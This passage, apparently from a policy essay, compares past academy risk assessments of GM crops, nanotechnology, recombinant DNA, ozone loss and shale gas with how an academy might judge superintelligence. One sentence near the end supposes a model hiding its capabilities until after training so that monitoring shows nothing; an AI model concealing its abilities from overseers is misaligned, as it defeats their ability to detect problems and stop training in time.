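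Critics could fairly reply that national trends are too crude to reveal a small effect, and the committee admitted that it could not rule out subtle or slow effects. But later research does not seem to have overturned the finding on health. The committee was less favorable about the crops' performance than its critics sometimes implied. It found no sign that they had made American yields rise faster, and it called the spread of herbicide-resistant weeds a major problem, which it still is. It also repeated the 1987 advice to regulate a new crop for its traits and not for the method used to make it.

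The Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering had less evidence when they reported on nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules, in July 2004. They expected most of it to pose no new risks, but made an exception for loose manufactured particles and tubes, which can behave differently from larger pieces of the same substance. Until more research was done, they wanted factories to treat these as hazardous and avoid releasing them, and safety regulators to assess them as new chemicals. Some campaigners, who had already called for a moratorium, thought these recommendations too mild.

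Later evidence supported the academies' warning. In 2008 researchers injected long carbon nanotubes into mice and saw the kind of inflammation that asbestos causes, and in 2014 the World Health Organization's cancer agency listed one type of nanotube as a possible cause of cancer. Governments were slow to act on the advice. Britain declined to set up the research centre the academies wanted, and in 2007 the government's own science advisers criticised it for doing too little research on the hazards. EU chemicals law gained specific requirements for nanomaterials only in 2020, sixteen years after the report.

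The same report dealt with an extreme risk that nobody could test. Some people feared that tiny machines might one day copy themselves without limit and consume the living world, a fear known as "grey goo". The working group saw no evidence that anyone could build such machines in the foreseeable future, and advised regulators to concentrate on nearer problems. Twenty-two years later, nobody has built one. But the group had judged that the machines would not exist, not that people could control them if they did. An academy can't dismiss superintelligence in the same way while several of the world's richest companies are trying to build it.

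### Which case superintelligence resembles

In these cases, academies did best when a new technology altered something scientists already understood. An engineered bacterium is still a bacterium, and breeders had long been changing crops. The 1987 principle was to look at what the product can do, and a superintelligence could do things that today's models cannot. Assessors who follow that principle could not assume that the usual methods will cover superintelligence, even if it is just a larger version of today's AI.

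Recombinant DNA is the most encouraging precedent, because scientists asked for a pause, did some research and then relaxed the rules as the evidence came in. Three conditions let them do this within a few years, and none would hold for superintelligence: the tests were cheap, the most worrying experiments could take place in sealed rooms, and no company had yet spent billions of dollars on the result.

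The closest precedent for estimating the risk from superintelligence is the academy's work on ozone loss before 1985. Like the ozone panels, a committee on superintelligence would be extending a model well beyond the conditions in which anyone had tested it. It could vary every number it knew to be uncertain and report a careful range, but the range would still leave out whatever its members had not thought of. The committee would probably be worse off than the ozone panels, which at least had the main mechanism right. If its estimate jumped between reports, as the academy's did from 1976 to 1984, Congress should take the jumps as a sign of how little the committee knew, even if the latest range was narrow.

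The shale gas case is the best guide to what might happen after a favourable finding. "Safe if well regulated" is the verdict an academy would find easiest to give, and it leaves other people to make the regulation work for years afterwards. The delayed earthquake is a particular warning for anyone who plans to train more powerful AI and stop at the first bad sign. If a model hid what it could do until after training, monitoring might show no problem until it was too late to stop.

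Farman's group found the ozone hole because British scientists had been measuring ozone in Antarctica since 1957, long before anyone suspected CFCs of damaging it. A committee that judged superintelligence safe should likewise say which observations would show that its model had missed something, and who would make them.
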